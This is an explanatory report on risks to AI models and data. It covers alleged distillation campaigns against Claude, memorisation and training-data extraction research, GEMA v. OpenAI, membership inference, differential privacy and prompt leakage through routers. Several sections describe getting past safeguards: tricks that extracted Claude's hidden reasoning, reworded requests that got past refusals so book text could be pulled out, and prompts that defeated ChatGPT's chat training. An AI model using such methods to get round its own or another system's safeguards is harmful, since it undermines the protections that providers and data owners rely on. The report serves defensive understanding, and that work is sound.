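| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 13 million | Not given separately |
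| Moonshot AI | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Not given separately |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one operation |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one operation |
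| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |

The counts don't measure training data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' questions to Claude, presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges. Alibaba allegedly also used Claude as a research assistant. The rise since February doesn't prove that distillation grew as much, because the periods differ in length and Anthropic may have become better at finding such traffic.

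Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, details attached to the requests, and reports from other companies that saw the same actors. It matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and it matched the timing of MiniMax's campaign to MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These details make the attribution credible, but outsiders can't check it without the underlying records.

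*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, supports the accusations. It names six firms, including StepFun, which Anthropic's reports don't discuss, and calls distillation "the core" of the firms' development strategy. It also lists the models that each firm allegedly used, but not all of these details are credible. DeepSeek allegedly distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in early 2025, GPT-5 that August and Sonnet 4.5 that September, so at least some of the dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.

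On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI found related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. IBTimes UK also covers a later report, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. Nobody has published server logs or training data that would confirm it.

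Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* noted that none of the three laboratories had replied to the February accusations. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, none of the six firms answered requests for comment on the agencies' advisory, but Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's development in AI.

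### What the answers cost and what they were worth

A distiller can collect answers for much less than it costs to develop the teacher. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in the alleged Alibaba campaign, at a list price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. If a prompt has 1,000 tokens and the answer 2,000, an exchange costs 5.5 cents. At that price, 16 million exchanges, the total that Anthropic reported in February, would cost $880,000. Programming agents read much more text, and with 50,000 input tokens per exchange the bill would be $4.8 million. Shared subscriptions and stolen accounts would reduce either sum.

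By comparison, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and the leading models of 2026 probably cost more. But besides $880,000 worth of answers, the distiller needs a student model that already handles language well, chips to train it on, and researchers who know how to train it. The answers mainly replace the costly work of writing difficult problems with good solutions.

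The three agencies call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. At list price, the 16 million exchanges of all three laboratories would add only about 16 per cent to that figure. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would add about $8,000. If the accusation is true, DeepSeek's figure mainly leaves out the money that American developers spent on improving the models it distilled.

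How much the student models improved is much less certain. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios, a White House official, said distillation lets foreign firms release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. Just Security, a law and policy journal, says Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and cites the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain how they stay so close with far fewer chips. Neither claim separates the effect of distillation from that of the laboratories' own research. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) likewise criticises the September disclosures for counting exchanges without measuring what distillation contributed.

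To find out how much a student model gains from a teacher's answers, somebody would have to train it with and without them and compare the results. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in areas such as coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That makes a real benefit plausible, but a laboratory that already has good training data might gain less than Anthropic's test model did.

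The accusers also have interests of their own. Anthropic has long supported export controls on chips and uses the campaigns as an argument for them. Lichtenberg (2026) places the dispute in a long debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins, and Computer Weekly points out that many people have accused the same American firms of training on others' work without permission. The American industry is also divided. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive published a letter in July 2026, co-signed by Meta and Microsoft among others, urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate model development with unauthorised copying.

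### Does anyone copy an ordinary company's model?

All these accusations concern the world's leading models, but researchers have also copied a more ordinary company's model. In 2019, they collected the scores that Proofpoint, an email security company, wrote into email headers, and used them to build a copy of its email classifier. An attacker could study the copy to learn how to word a malicious email to get a better score. The work is known as Proof Pudding, and the flaw is catalogued as CVE-2019-20634.

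Proof Pudding was a demonstration, and confirmed cases of a competitor copying an ordinary company's model are hard to find. Owners may miss some copying, but few competitors are likely to try it. As Hector pointed out, anyone who wants a capable model can download an open one. A competitor would want the insurer's fine-tuned model only for the insurer's know-how about claims, and it usually can't query a model that only the insurer's staff can use.

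If the insurer sold access to that model, for example to smaller insurers, a customer could buy 50,000 answers at 5.5 cents each for $2,750. That many answers might be enough to copy how the model does one narrow task, such as deciding which claims need an inspection. They would cost far less than the insurer would have spent on collecting and labelling ten years of decisions.

For now, ordinary companies are more likely to pay for the copying of somebody else's model. Distillers often buy access from "transfer stations", unofficial resellers that let customers in blocked countries use American models. Unit 42 found that many of these resellers run on stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify a paying customer's software. In some cases attackers connected a stolen key to a transfer station within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before the victim stopped them. Victims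 are unlikely to get the money back.

Such a theft doesn't expose the victim's model, and most transfer-station customers are developers looking for a discount. It belongs in the risk register as a billing loss. OWASP's Top 10 likewise lists model copying under "unbounded consumption", together with runaway use. Spending limits with alerts and keys that expire quickly reduce this loss at little cost, though a limit set too low can cut off the claims handlers on a busy day.

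### Limits, identity checks and detection

A rate limit caps how many queries an account can send in a given time. It can stop someone with a single account, but large campaigns spread their queries across many accounts. In the campaigns Anthropic reported in February, the average account sent about 700 queries in total. At the peak of the alleged Alibaba campaign, accounts averaged around 860 a day. A limit low enough to block those accounts would also block a company that summarises a thousand claims every night.

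Identity checks make each new account more expensive. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans those who fail. Resellers respond with false identities and stolen keys. A stolen key is especially useful because it belongs to a company already accepted as legitimate. Honest customers also have to hand over documents and may lose access while they wait.

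Providers can also look for patterns across accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs from the agencies' advisory, such as use around the clock without pauses, new subscriptions that reach their maximum at once, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which becomes suspicious only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Proxy services hide such patterns by mixing in unrelated customers' requests. The insurer's nightly batch of near-identical prompts could trigger a false alarm, although it would come from one known account.

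Anthropic said early evidence suggested that distillers had collected 90 to 99 per cent less data because of its newer safeguards, IBTimes UK reports. If the figure is right, detection works much better than the February account suggested. But Anthropic can measure only the campaigns it detects, so the true reduction would be smaller if some distillers escaped notice.

Some of the copying has also moved to other models and providers. Anthropic saw Zhipu's staff give up on Anthropic's Fable model, which had stronger cyber safeguards, and switch to the older Opus 4.6 and another company's model. IBTimes UK's sources say that tighter controls at Anthropic also pushed laboratories towards OpenAI. NIST calls this threat shifting, and it means that one provider's success in blocking copying may not reduce it overall. The agencies therefore want providers to share what they detect, which would also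 spread information about customers who did nothing wrong.

### Withholding or altering the answers

Withholding token scores makes the attack by Carlini and colleagues more expensive, but doesn't block it if customers can still raise the scores of chosen tokens. Withholding reasoning makes distillation less effective. Claude now shows customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. It also returns a coded reference to the original reasoning so that a customer's software can continue a conversation. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved this reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. Another laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

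Anthropic's next countermeasure, introduced with Fable 5.1, stops new API accounts from changing the text before Claude's reasoning, a common way to make the model reveal that reasoning. Such measures also make honest developers' work harder. Without token scores, they can't easily tell when a model is unsure, and a summary of the reasoning may leave out the faulty step that led the insurer's assistant to misread a policy.

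The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. According to Help Net Security, a provider could limit the depth of the reasoning, vary the style or switch the suspect to a weaker model without notice. This spoils the training data, and a distiller may not find out until the model trained on it performs badly. The Next Web objects that every false alarm gives an ordinary customer worse answers, with no way to know it. If this happened to the insurer, its tests, including those for prompt injection, would have been run on a different model from the one its handlers are using. A company that depends on a rented model should ask the provider whether it alters answers in this way and how customers can appeal.

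A watermark can help to prove copying. The provider slightly raises the model's probability of producing certain tokens, chosen with a secret key. A model trained on enough of these answers may pick up the same pattern, and the provider can test for it. Finding the pattern would be stronger evidence than similar wording, which alone doesn't show that one company trained on another's answers. But a copier can weaken the pattern by having another model rewrite the answers, and a strong watermark makes the text worse for all users. Anthropic does not list a watermark among its grounds for naming the laboratories.

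### Contracts and trade-secret law

Most leading providers forbid distillation in their terms. OpenAI's agreement generally bars customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, according to IBTimes UK. A provider can close the account of a customer who breaches the terms and may be able to sue, but the terms bind only customers who accepted them. SenseTime, another Chinese company, allegedly bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, which would let it train on them without opening an account. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers such purchases much harder to stop than direct queries.

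Honest companies can also break the terms. If the insurer trains a small model to classify claims on a rented model's answers to save money, it is distilling too. Whether that breaks the contract depends on what the provider counts as competing, so the insurer should check before it starts.

Trade-secret law fits the theft of a weights file better than it fits distillation. The owner has to show that it kept the information secret and that somebody obtained it by improper means. A provider gives its model's answers to customers, and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't count reverse engineering as improper. A provider might have a better case if the copier used fraudulent accounts or tricks to extract hidden reasoning. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies chose lobbying over lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines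 distillation.

Political pressure may not be much more effective. Lawfare expects the resale market to adapt to anything short of an outright ban. It considers action against specific companies more promising, although the wider trade dispute between the two countries would complicate that.

An insurer that sells access to its own model can make copying harder without waiting for the law to settle. It probably has only dozens of business customers, so it can identify each one, agree on a normal volume of queries and return only the decision they need, without the exact scores. Some customers may want those scores to rank claims, and the insurer could offer them under a stricter contract.

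## When does a model reveal its training data, and what prevents it?

Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word. The risk depends mainly on how often a text appeared in that data. Researchers have recovered nearly complete copies of famous novels from commercial chatbots, but in published tests they have hardly ever recovered a phone number that occurs only once in a company's training files.

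### What counts as memorised

A model has memorised a text if somebody can reconstruct that text from the model by any means, including by studying its weights. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the text in its output. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that a successful extraction proves memorisation, because the text could not have come from anywhere else. This assumes that the text was not in the context window. A failed extraction is much weaker evidence that the text was not memorised, since a different prompt might have worked.

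*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains some k tokens followed by s, and the model produces s when it receives those k tokens and picks the most probable token at every step. Suppose a claim file in the training data includes "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable.

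Only someone who has the training data can run this test, so it suits a company auditing its own model. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) calls memorisation found this way "discoverable". It reserves "extractable" for text that an attacker without the training data can obtain by finding a prompt that works.

Membership inference reveals less than extraction, because the attacker already has a record and is only trying to find out whether it was in the training data. This can still do harm. If the insurer trained a model only on cases of suspected fraud, anyone who learned that a customer's file was in the training data would know that the insurer had suspected that customer.

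### Why a model stores some texts

A model can predict most text from general patterns, such as grammar or the usual structure of a claims letter. But no pattern predicts the digits of a customer's phone number, so the model can only get them right by storing them. Seeing the number once changes the model's weights very little, and later training on other text may undo the change, but each repetition pushes the weights in the same direction again.

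Carlini and colleagues measured how often four GPT-Neo models reproduced text from their training data. The models have between 125 million and 6 billion weights and were trained on the same public collection of text. The researchers deliberately chose many heavily repeated passages, gave each model the beginning and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. A model ten times as large completed 19 percentage points more of the passages. The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training data, but often reproduced those that occurred hundreds of times. The largest model also completed more passages when given a longer beginning, rising from 33 per cent with 50 tokens of context to 65 per cent with 450.

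To check that the completions were not just good guesses, the researchers gave the same passages to a GPT-2 model trained on different data. It completed about 6 per cent of them, compared with 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. All these percentages come from a sample with many duplicates. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1 per cent of its full training data.

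These models are old and small by current standards. Later studies found exceptions, but repetition has remained the best predictor of what a model will reveal.

### From GPT-2 to a production chatbot

The first large extraction experiment targeted GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-2 could leak many individual training texts, although on average it predicted new text almost as well as its training text. Many people had assumed that this similar performance ruled out such leaks. The researchers generated a very large number of texts with GPT-2 and selected those to which it assigned a much higher probability than a smaller model or a compression program did. OpenAI then checked 1,800 candidates against the training data and confirmed 604 as memorised.

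Of these, 46 contained the names of people who were not in the news, and 16 contained private individuals' contact details. Some strings came from a single document, but nine random strings examined more closely each occurred at least ten times within their document. In a separate test with web addresses from a single page, the largest GPT-2 model reproduced every listed address that occurred 33 times or more, and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. Training went through the whole collection about 12 times, so GPT-2 processed an address with 33 copies roughly 400 times.

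In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extended the work to ChatGPT. When they asked the chatbot to continue web text, it reproduced almost none of its training data. They then found an unusual prompt that made the model drop its conversational style and produce text like that on ordinary web pages. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages of training data, the longest over 4,000 characters. They checked 15,000 outputs for personal data, and 16.9 per cent contained memorised details such as phone numbers or email addresses.

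The attack worked only on that model, and the researchers gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing it. They also gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 passages that it had already revealed, and it completed only 3.5 per cent of them. A closely related OpenAI model with no chat training completed 75 per cent. Chat training had mostly hidden the memorised text without removing it, so, as the researchers warned, a company that tests a chatbot with ordinary questions may wrongly conclude that it has memorised nothing.

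### Whole books from open and commercial models

Average rates also don't show how much of a particular work a model has memorised. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. At every tenth character in each book, they gave the model 50 tokens of the text and computed the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50.

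This probability, p, is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens. Even if the model gave each correct token a 90 per cent chance, p would be only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1 per cent, meaning the model would reproduce it at least once in 1,000 attempts on average. Unfamiliar prose falls far below this threshold. In one novel published after the models were trained, no passage apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations reached even a trillionth of it.

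Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages in the Books3 collection, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. Passages that the model had at least a 1 per cent chance of reproducing covered 91 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel, but less than 0.4 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous fantasy novel. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book, the model wrote out nearly all of it. Pythia 12B, a smaller model also trained on Books3, had memorised almost none of that book.

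Commercial models also have safeguards against copying. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. The researchers supplied the opening words of a book, asked the model to continue, and then kept asking for more. Two models refused at first, so the researchers sent altered versions of the request until one got through. They counted only passages of at least 100 nearly identical words in the right order. The results for the first Harry Potter novel were as follows:

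| Model | Share of the book recovered | Altered requests before the model complied | Cost of the continuation stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None needed | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None needed | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 |

GPT-4.1 resisted best and refused to continue after the first chapter. But repeating a refused request sometimes worked, so the model may have memorised more than the 4 per cent that the procedure recovered. The researchers used different settings for each model and warn against reading the results as a ranking. Most of their runs with other books recovered 10 per cent or less, and the procedure failed on all four models for one romance novel, *The Duchess War*.

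Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages can't be applied to the systems companies rent today. Some of the output was also made up. For *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 produced scenes with the right characters and a similar plot, but no copied passage long enough to count. A company that finds an apparently leaked record in a model's answer should therefore compare it with the original before treating it as a leak.

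### GEMA v. OpenAI

A German court has treated such memorised text as a copy of the original. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training.

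The court rejected OpenAI's arguments that its models reflect statistical patterns rather than store particular texts, and that the answers result from what users ask. It held that lyrics that can be retrieved from a model are fixed in its weights, even if only as probabilities, and that fixing them there is already a reproduction under copyright law. GEMA did not have to show where in the weights the lyrics were. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* adds that the court rejected OpenAI's reliance on the European exception for text and data mining because it held that the exception covers temporary analysis but not lasting copies. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the answers.

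Ahmed and colleagues described the ruling as under appeal in January 2026, and Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported on the appeal in April. OpenAI maintained that the court had misunderstood how its models work.

The same court has since repeated its view in a case against the AI music company Suno. Rath's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrecht gegen KI-Musikfirma* (2026) reported in July that Suno has to pay damages. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly. The article adds that a British court had taken the opposite view in a case brought by the picture agency Getty. Two US judges had found that training can be lawful, but Ahmed and colleagues point out that the plaintiffs in those cases had not shown that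 anyone could extract much of their work.

The Munich ruling rests on OpenAI's control over the training, so it poses little risk to an insurer that only rents a model. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on repair manuals without a licence might be more exposed. The ruling concerns copyright and does not settle whether a memorised phone number counts as stored personal data. But if a regulator applied the same reasoning to personal data, a customer's deletion request could extend to the model's weights, and the only exact way to remove a record from them is to retrain the model.

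### Why famous novels say little about company secrets

The books that models reproduced almost whole are among the most widely copied texts on the internet, while a claimant's letter to the insurer has no such copies. The experiments with commercial models could hardly have detected a leak of such a letter. Nasr and colleagues, for example, counted an output as memorised only if they found it in nine terabytes of public web text, so they would have classed a private letter revealed by ChatGPT as new writing.

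These experiments therefore leave open whether unique records leak. The insurer also can't assume that its records are unique. A claim file may be unique, but a garage's email address appears in every estimate it sends, and a customer's phone number may appear in the signatures of 40 emails. To find out how often such details leak, researchers have to put known examples into the training data.

### Leakage after fine-tuning

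In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) mixed 800 email addresses and phone numbers into 75,000 ordinary training examples, with each value appearing between one and 50 times. They then fine-tuned four small models of 1 to 2 billion weights on this data. Their attacker knew the text before a value but not the value itself, and could only query the finished model.

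Gemma 2 2B revealed 47 per cent of the values that appeared five times and 88 per cent of those that appeared ten times. For Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 16 and 64 per cent. Gemma 3 1B revealed almost none of the values that appeared up to ten times, but 62 per cent of those that appeared 50 times. The number of repetitions at which leakage starts therefore varies several-fold between models of similar size, so a company can't rely on a safe limit from somebody else's test.

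Values in some groups might have been easier to memorise than those in others, so the researchers also trained Gemma 2 on the same 50 values at increasing frequencies. None leaked when each appeared once. On average, 36 per cent leaked at five appearances and 90 per cent at ten.

In the main experiment, Gemma 3 revealed a few values that appeared once or twice in its training data when the attacker made ten attempts at each. The highest rate for such values was about one in 500, which would matter to an insurer with 100,000 customers. But the estimate is very uncertain because there were so few cases, and some email addresses may be easy to guess from a name in the preceding text.

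Two features of the test probably made leakage more likely than it would be at the insurer. One of the training tasks was to find and repeat personal details, and the attacker had the exact words that preceded each value. But the test may also understate the risk, because larger models tend to memorise more, and the researchers trained only a small set of additional weights (a method called LoRA) and went through the data just three times. The insurer should count both copies and passes, because a model trains on a value with ten copies 30 times in three passes and 100 times in ten.

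### How to judge a membership inference attack

An average score can make a harmless membership inference attack look dangerous, or the reverse. Suppose the insurer trained its fraud model on the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 customers, and two attackers each try to find out which customers those were.

| | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in the training data whom it flags (true-positive rate) | 50% | 5% |
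| Other customers whom it flags (false-positive rate) | 5% | 0.01% |
| Correctly flagged | 500 | 50 |
| Wrongly flagged | 4,950 | About 10 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 9% | 83% |
| Accuracy on an equal mix of both groups | 72.5% | 52.5% |

On an equal mix of members and non-members, the second attack is barely more accurate than random guessing. But it identifies 50 members with considerable certainty, while more than nine in ten of the people the first attack flags are not members. An auditor should therefore fix a very low false-positive rate, such as one in 10,000, and measure how many true members an attack finds at that rate.

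Many studies instead report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a random training record gets a higher score than a random record from outside the training data. Noor and colleagues measured AUCs between 0.51 and 0.74 after ordinary fine-tuning, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC averages over all false-positive rates, so the insurer can't tell from these values whether anyone could carry out the second kind of attack.

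Membership scores also predict extraction poorly. Noor and colleagues checked whether the values with the strongest signs of membership were the ones that later leaked. One modern attack predicted leakage barely better than chance (AUC 0.54), and a simpler measure reached 0.69. A company that wants to know whether phone numbers can be extracted from its model should test this by trying to extract some.

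### Leaving data out and removing duplicates

Data that never enters the training set can't leak from the weights. Before training, the insurer can replace names, phone numbers and policy numbers with placeholders, which does little harm to a model that learns which claims to inspect. But automatic tools miss some details, and Carlini and colleagues advised in 2020 that such cleaning can only be a first line of defence.

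Removing duplicates from training data helps if it also catches text repeated within a document. OpenAI removed duplicate documents from GPT-2's training data, but this left all 30 copies of a string repeated inside one document. Nasr and colleagues compared Pythia models trained with and without document-level removal. The estimated amount of extractable text fell by about 5 per cent for the smaller model and hardly at all for the larger one.

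For the insurer, the relevant count is the number of copies of each sensitive value. If it strips email signatures and quoted replies, a number that appeared 40 times may appear only once or twice. The results of Noor and colleagues suggest that the model could then leak very few of the repeated values instead of most of them. This would require some data preparation and reduce accuracy very little.

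### Filters and access limits

Output filters look for memorised text in a model's answers. Google's filter for copyrighted text stopped some of the runs by Ahmed and colleagues, but they got past it by changing their settings and rewording their request. They avoided refusals from Claude 3.7 Sonnet just by keeping its answers shorter. An output filter has to recognise an enormous number of protected texts, including slightly altered ones.

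The insurer has the narrower problem of ensuring that any phone number its assistant mentions comes from a document in the context window. Software can check this and block any number that doesn't, including invented ones. The check would fail if someone asked for the digits spelled out as words, so it protects better against accidental leaks than against a determined attacker.

Limits on access help against some attacks. Extracting the Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 480 requests, which a provider can notice, but an attacker who knows the sentence before a customer's phone number in the training data may need only one. Letting only staff query the fine-tuned model removes most potential attackers. Withholding token scores makes membership inference harder, because many such attacks rely on those scores, and also hinders model extraction.

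### Differential privacy

None of these controls comes with a guarantee. Differential privacy does, because it limits how much any single record can influence the finished model. Suppose D and D′ are two sets of training data that differ in one record, and M is a training procedure that involves some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

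P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one customer's record can raise the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. If ε and δ were both 0, no record would have any influence, so the model could not learn from the data.

The usual method, DP-SGD, changes how training uses each example. Ordinary training computes a change to the weights from each example in a batch and applies the average. DP-SGD first shrinks any change above a fixed size, a step called clipping, and then adds random noise to the total. Clipping limits how much one record can affect the weights, and the noise masks the effect that remains. The noise also obscures rare but useful patterns, which makes the model less accurate.

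Noor and colleagues used ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001. Since e⁵ is about 148, a membership inference attack that wrongly flags one outsider in 10,000 can correctly flag at most 148 × 0.0001 + 0.00001, or about 1.5 per cent of the members. For an attack that wrongly flags one outsider in 100, the same formula gives 148 per cent, which sets no limit. With ε = 1, the limit for that attack would be 2.7 per cent. A guarantee at ε = 5 is therefore useful against attacks that very rarely flag outsiders, but weakens as wrong flags become more common.

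δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition, and with the roughly 83,000 examples in this test it would publish 0.8 of a record on average. DP-SGD doesn't fail in that way, but the definition alone would allow it.

In practice, the protection was far stronger than the formula guarantees. The researchers tried to extract each value from every model trained with DP-SGD, and all 9,600 attempts failed. They also extracted nothing with ε at 3 or 8. But the attempts reused the same 800 values, and a more skilled attacker might have done better. Clipping without noise was not a reliable substitute, because Llama still revealed every value that appeared 50 times.

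The formal guarantee applies to a single record, so a phone number that appears in 50 records is much less protected. For all 50 together, ε is 250, which makes the guarantee effectively meaningless. Carlini and colleagues made the same point about duplicates in 2022. The insurer can solve this by treating everything about one customer as a single record, because it knows which customer each file belongs to. A developer that collects text from the web usually doesn't know which person each text belongs to. Protecting all of a customer's data as one record requires more noise or data from more customers.

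Accuracy fell sharply. The table compares two tasks: sorting news articles into four topics, and judging whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible answers.

| Model | Appearances at which at least half the values leaked, ordinary training | News topics: ordinary → DP-SGD | Sentence pairs: ordinary → DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 90% → 78% | 79% → 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 90% → 83% | 87% → 74% |
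| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 90% → 75% | 75% → 58% |
| VaultGemma 1B | Not reached by 50 | 89% → 48% | 54% → 32% |

VaultGemma's developers used differential privacy from the start, when they trained it on general text. After ordinary fine-tuning, it did nearly as well as Gemma 3 1B on news topics but 20 percentage points worse on sentence pairs. The two models may differ in other ways, so this comparison is only a rough measure of how private training affected performance. When fine-tuning also used DP-SGD, VaultGemma did no better than chance on sentence pairs.

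VaultGemma's original guarantee did not cover the new data either. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model revealed 46 per cent of the values that appeared 50 times. A company that buys a model advertised as private should ask which data the guarantee covers, because it usually won't cover the records the company adds.

An accuracy loss of 13 to 32 points on the harder task would make most claims assistants useless. The loss would probably be smaller with a larger model or more training data, but the insurer would have to measure that. Differential privacy makes the most sense where a company has to train on sensitive records and will let outsiders query the model.

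### Keeping secrets out of the weights

Often the insurer doesn't need to train the model on confidential data. When a handler asks about a customer's claim history, a search step can check that the handler is allowed to open the file and then fetch it. The same check can't be applied to data stored in the model's weights. The search also returns a corrected address as soon as the file is updated, whereas a fine-tuned model may keep repeating the old one.

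With retrieval, a prompt injection or a badly set permission can expose a whole document instead of a memorised fragment. An assistant also learns little judgement through retrieval. The few files that fit into its context window aren't enough for it to learn how experienced handlers recognise an inflated estimate.

The insurer can combine the two methods by fine-tuning on past decisions, with names, numbers and repeated passages removed, and leaving current customer data to the search step. To test the model before release, it could insert a few hundred invented phone numbers into the training data at different frequencies and try to extract them, as Noor and colleagues did. If it can't extract even those that appear as often as the most repeated real numbers, the remaining risk from the weights is probably small compared with the risk from the files.

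## How does confidential information leak from AI services without being memorised?

A prompt can leak wherever someone handles or stores it in readable form, even if no model trains on it. When a claims handler questions the insurer's assistant, the prompt contains parts of the claim file and may pass through several companies before a model answers. Encryption protects the text in transit, but each company normally decrypts it on arrival. In November 2026 the security firm Dragos reported that strangers had used login details it had planted in such prompts.

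### The path of one prompt

Suppose a handler gives the assistant a claimant's medical report and asks for a summary, and the insurer buys access to the model wherever it is cheapest. The prompt could go through these stages:

1. The assistant's software adds the system prompt and the search results, and usually saves the conversation. The insurer's administrators can read it there. If an outside vendor hosts the assistant, the vendor can too.
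2. A router receives the combined text. Routers such as OpenRouter offer many companies' models through one API and pass each request on to a company that can run the chosen model. The router can read the prompt and the answer.
3. The router may use a reseller, which buys model access from others and sells it on, often at a discount. A reseller can keep every prompt by switching on its ordinary logging.
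4. A hosting provider runs the model. Its administrators can usually read the prompt, and so can anyone who has broken into its machines. Some hosts forward the request to the model's developer instead of running the model themselves.
5. Each company may keep a log to find faults or catch misuse. Depending on the provider, Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports, the text stays there for days, months or indefinitely, and staff with access to the log can read it.
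6. Some providers later train models on stored prompts, as SC Media notes. Memorisation becomes possible only at this last stage.

The insurer chooses only the first company on this path and usually can't see the rest. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) describes a test in which researchers sent login keys through 28 paid and 400 free routers and watched for anyone using the keys. Seventeen of the free routers, about 4 per cent, used planted keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. One router emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose key the researchers had exposed. A large insurer is unlikely to choose a free router, but one of its programmers might use one to try a new model.

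### How a planted secret identifies a leak

Dragos ran a much larger test of the same kind. Moore (2026) published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. HD Moore, the firm's chief research officer, created Metasploit, a well-known tool for testing computer security. From July to November, his team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and credentials, including AWS keys that worked but led to an empty account.

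Each secret went into only one request to one provider, so when somebody used a secret, the researchers could look up the request and the route it had taken, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica. A login with a planted key is stronger evidence than a visit to a planted link, because software may open every link it finds in stored text, while nobody has an innocent reason to log in with a key from someone else's prompt.

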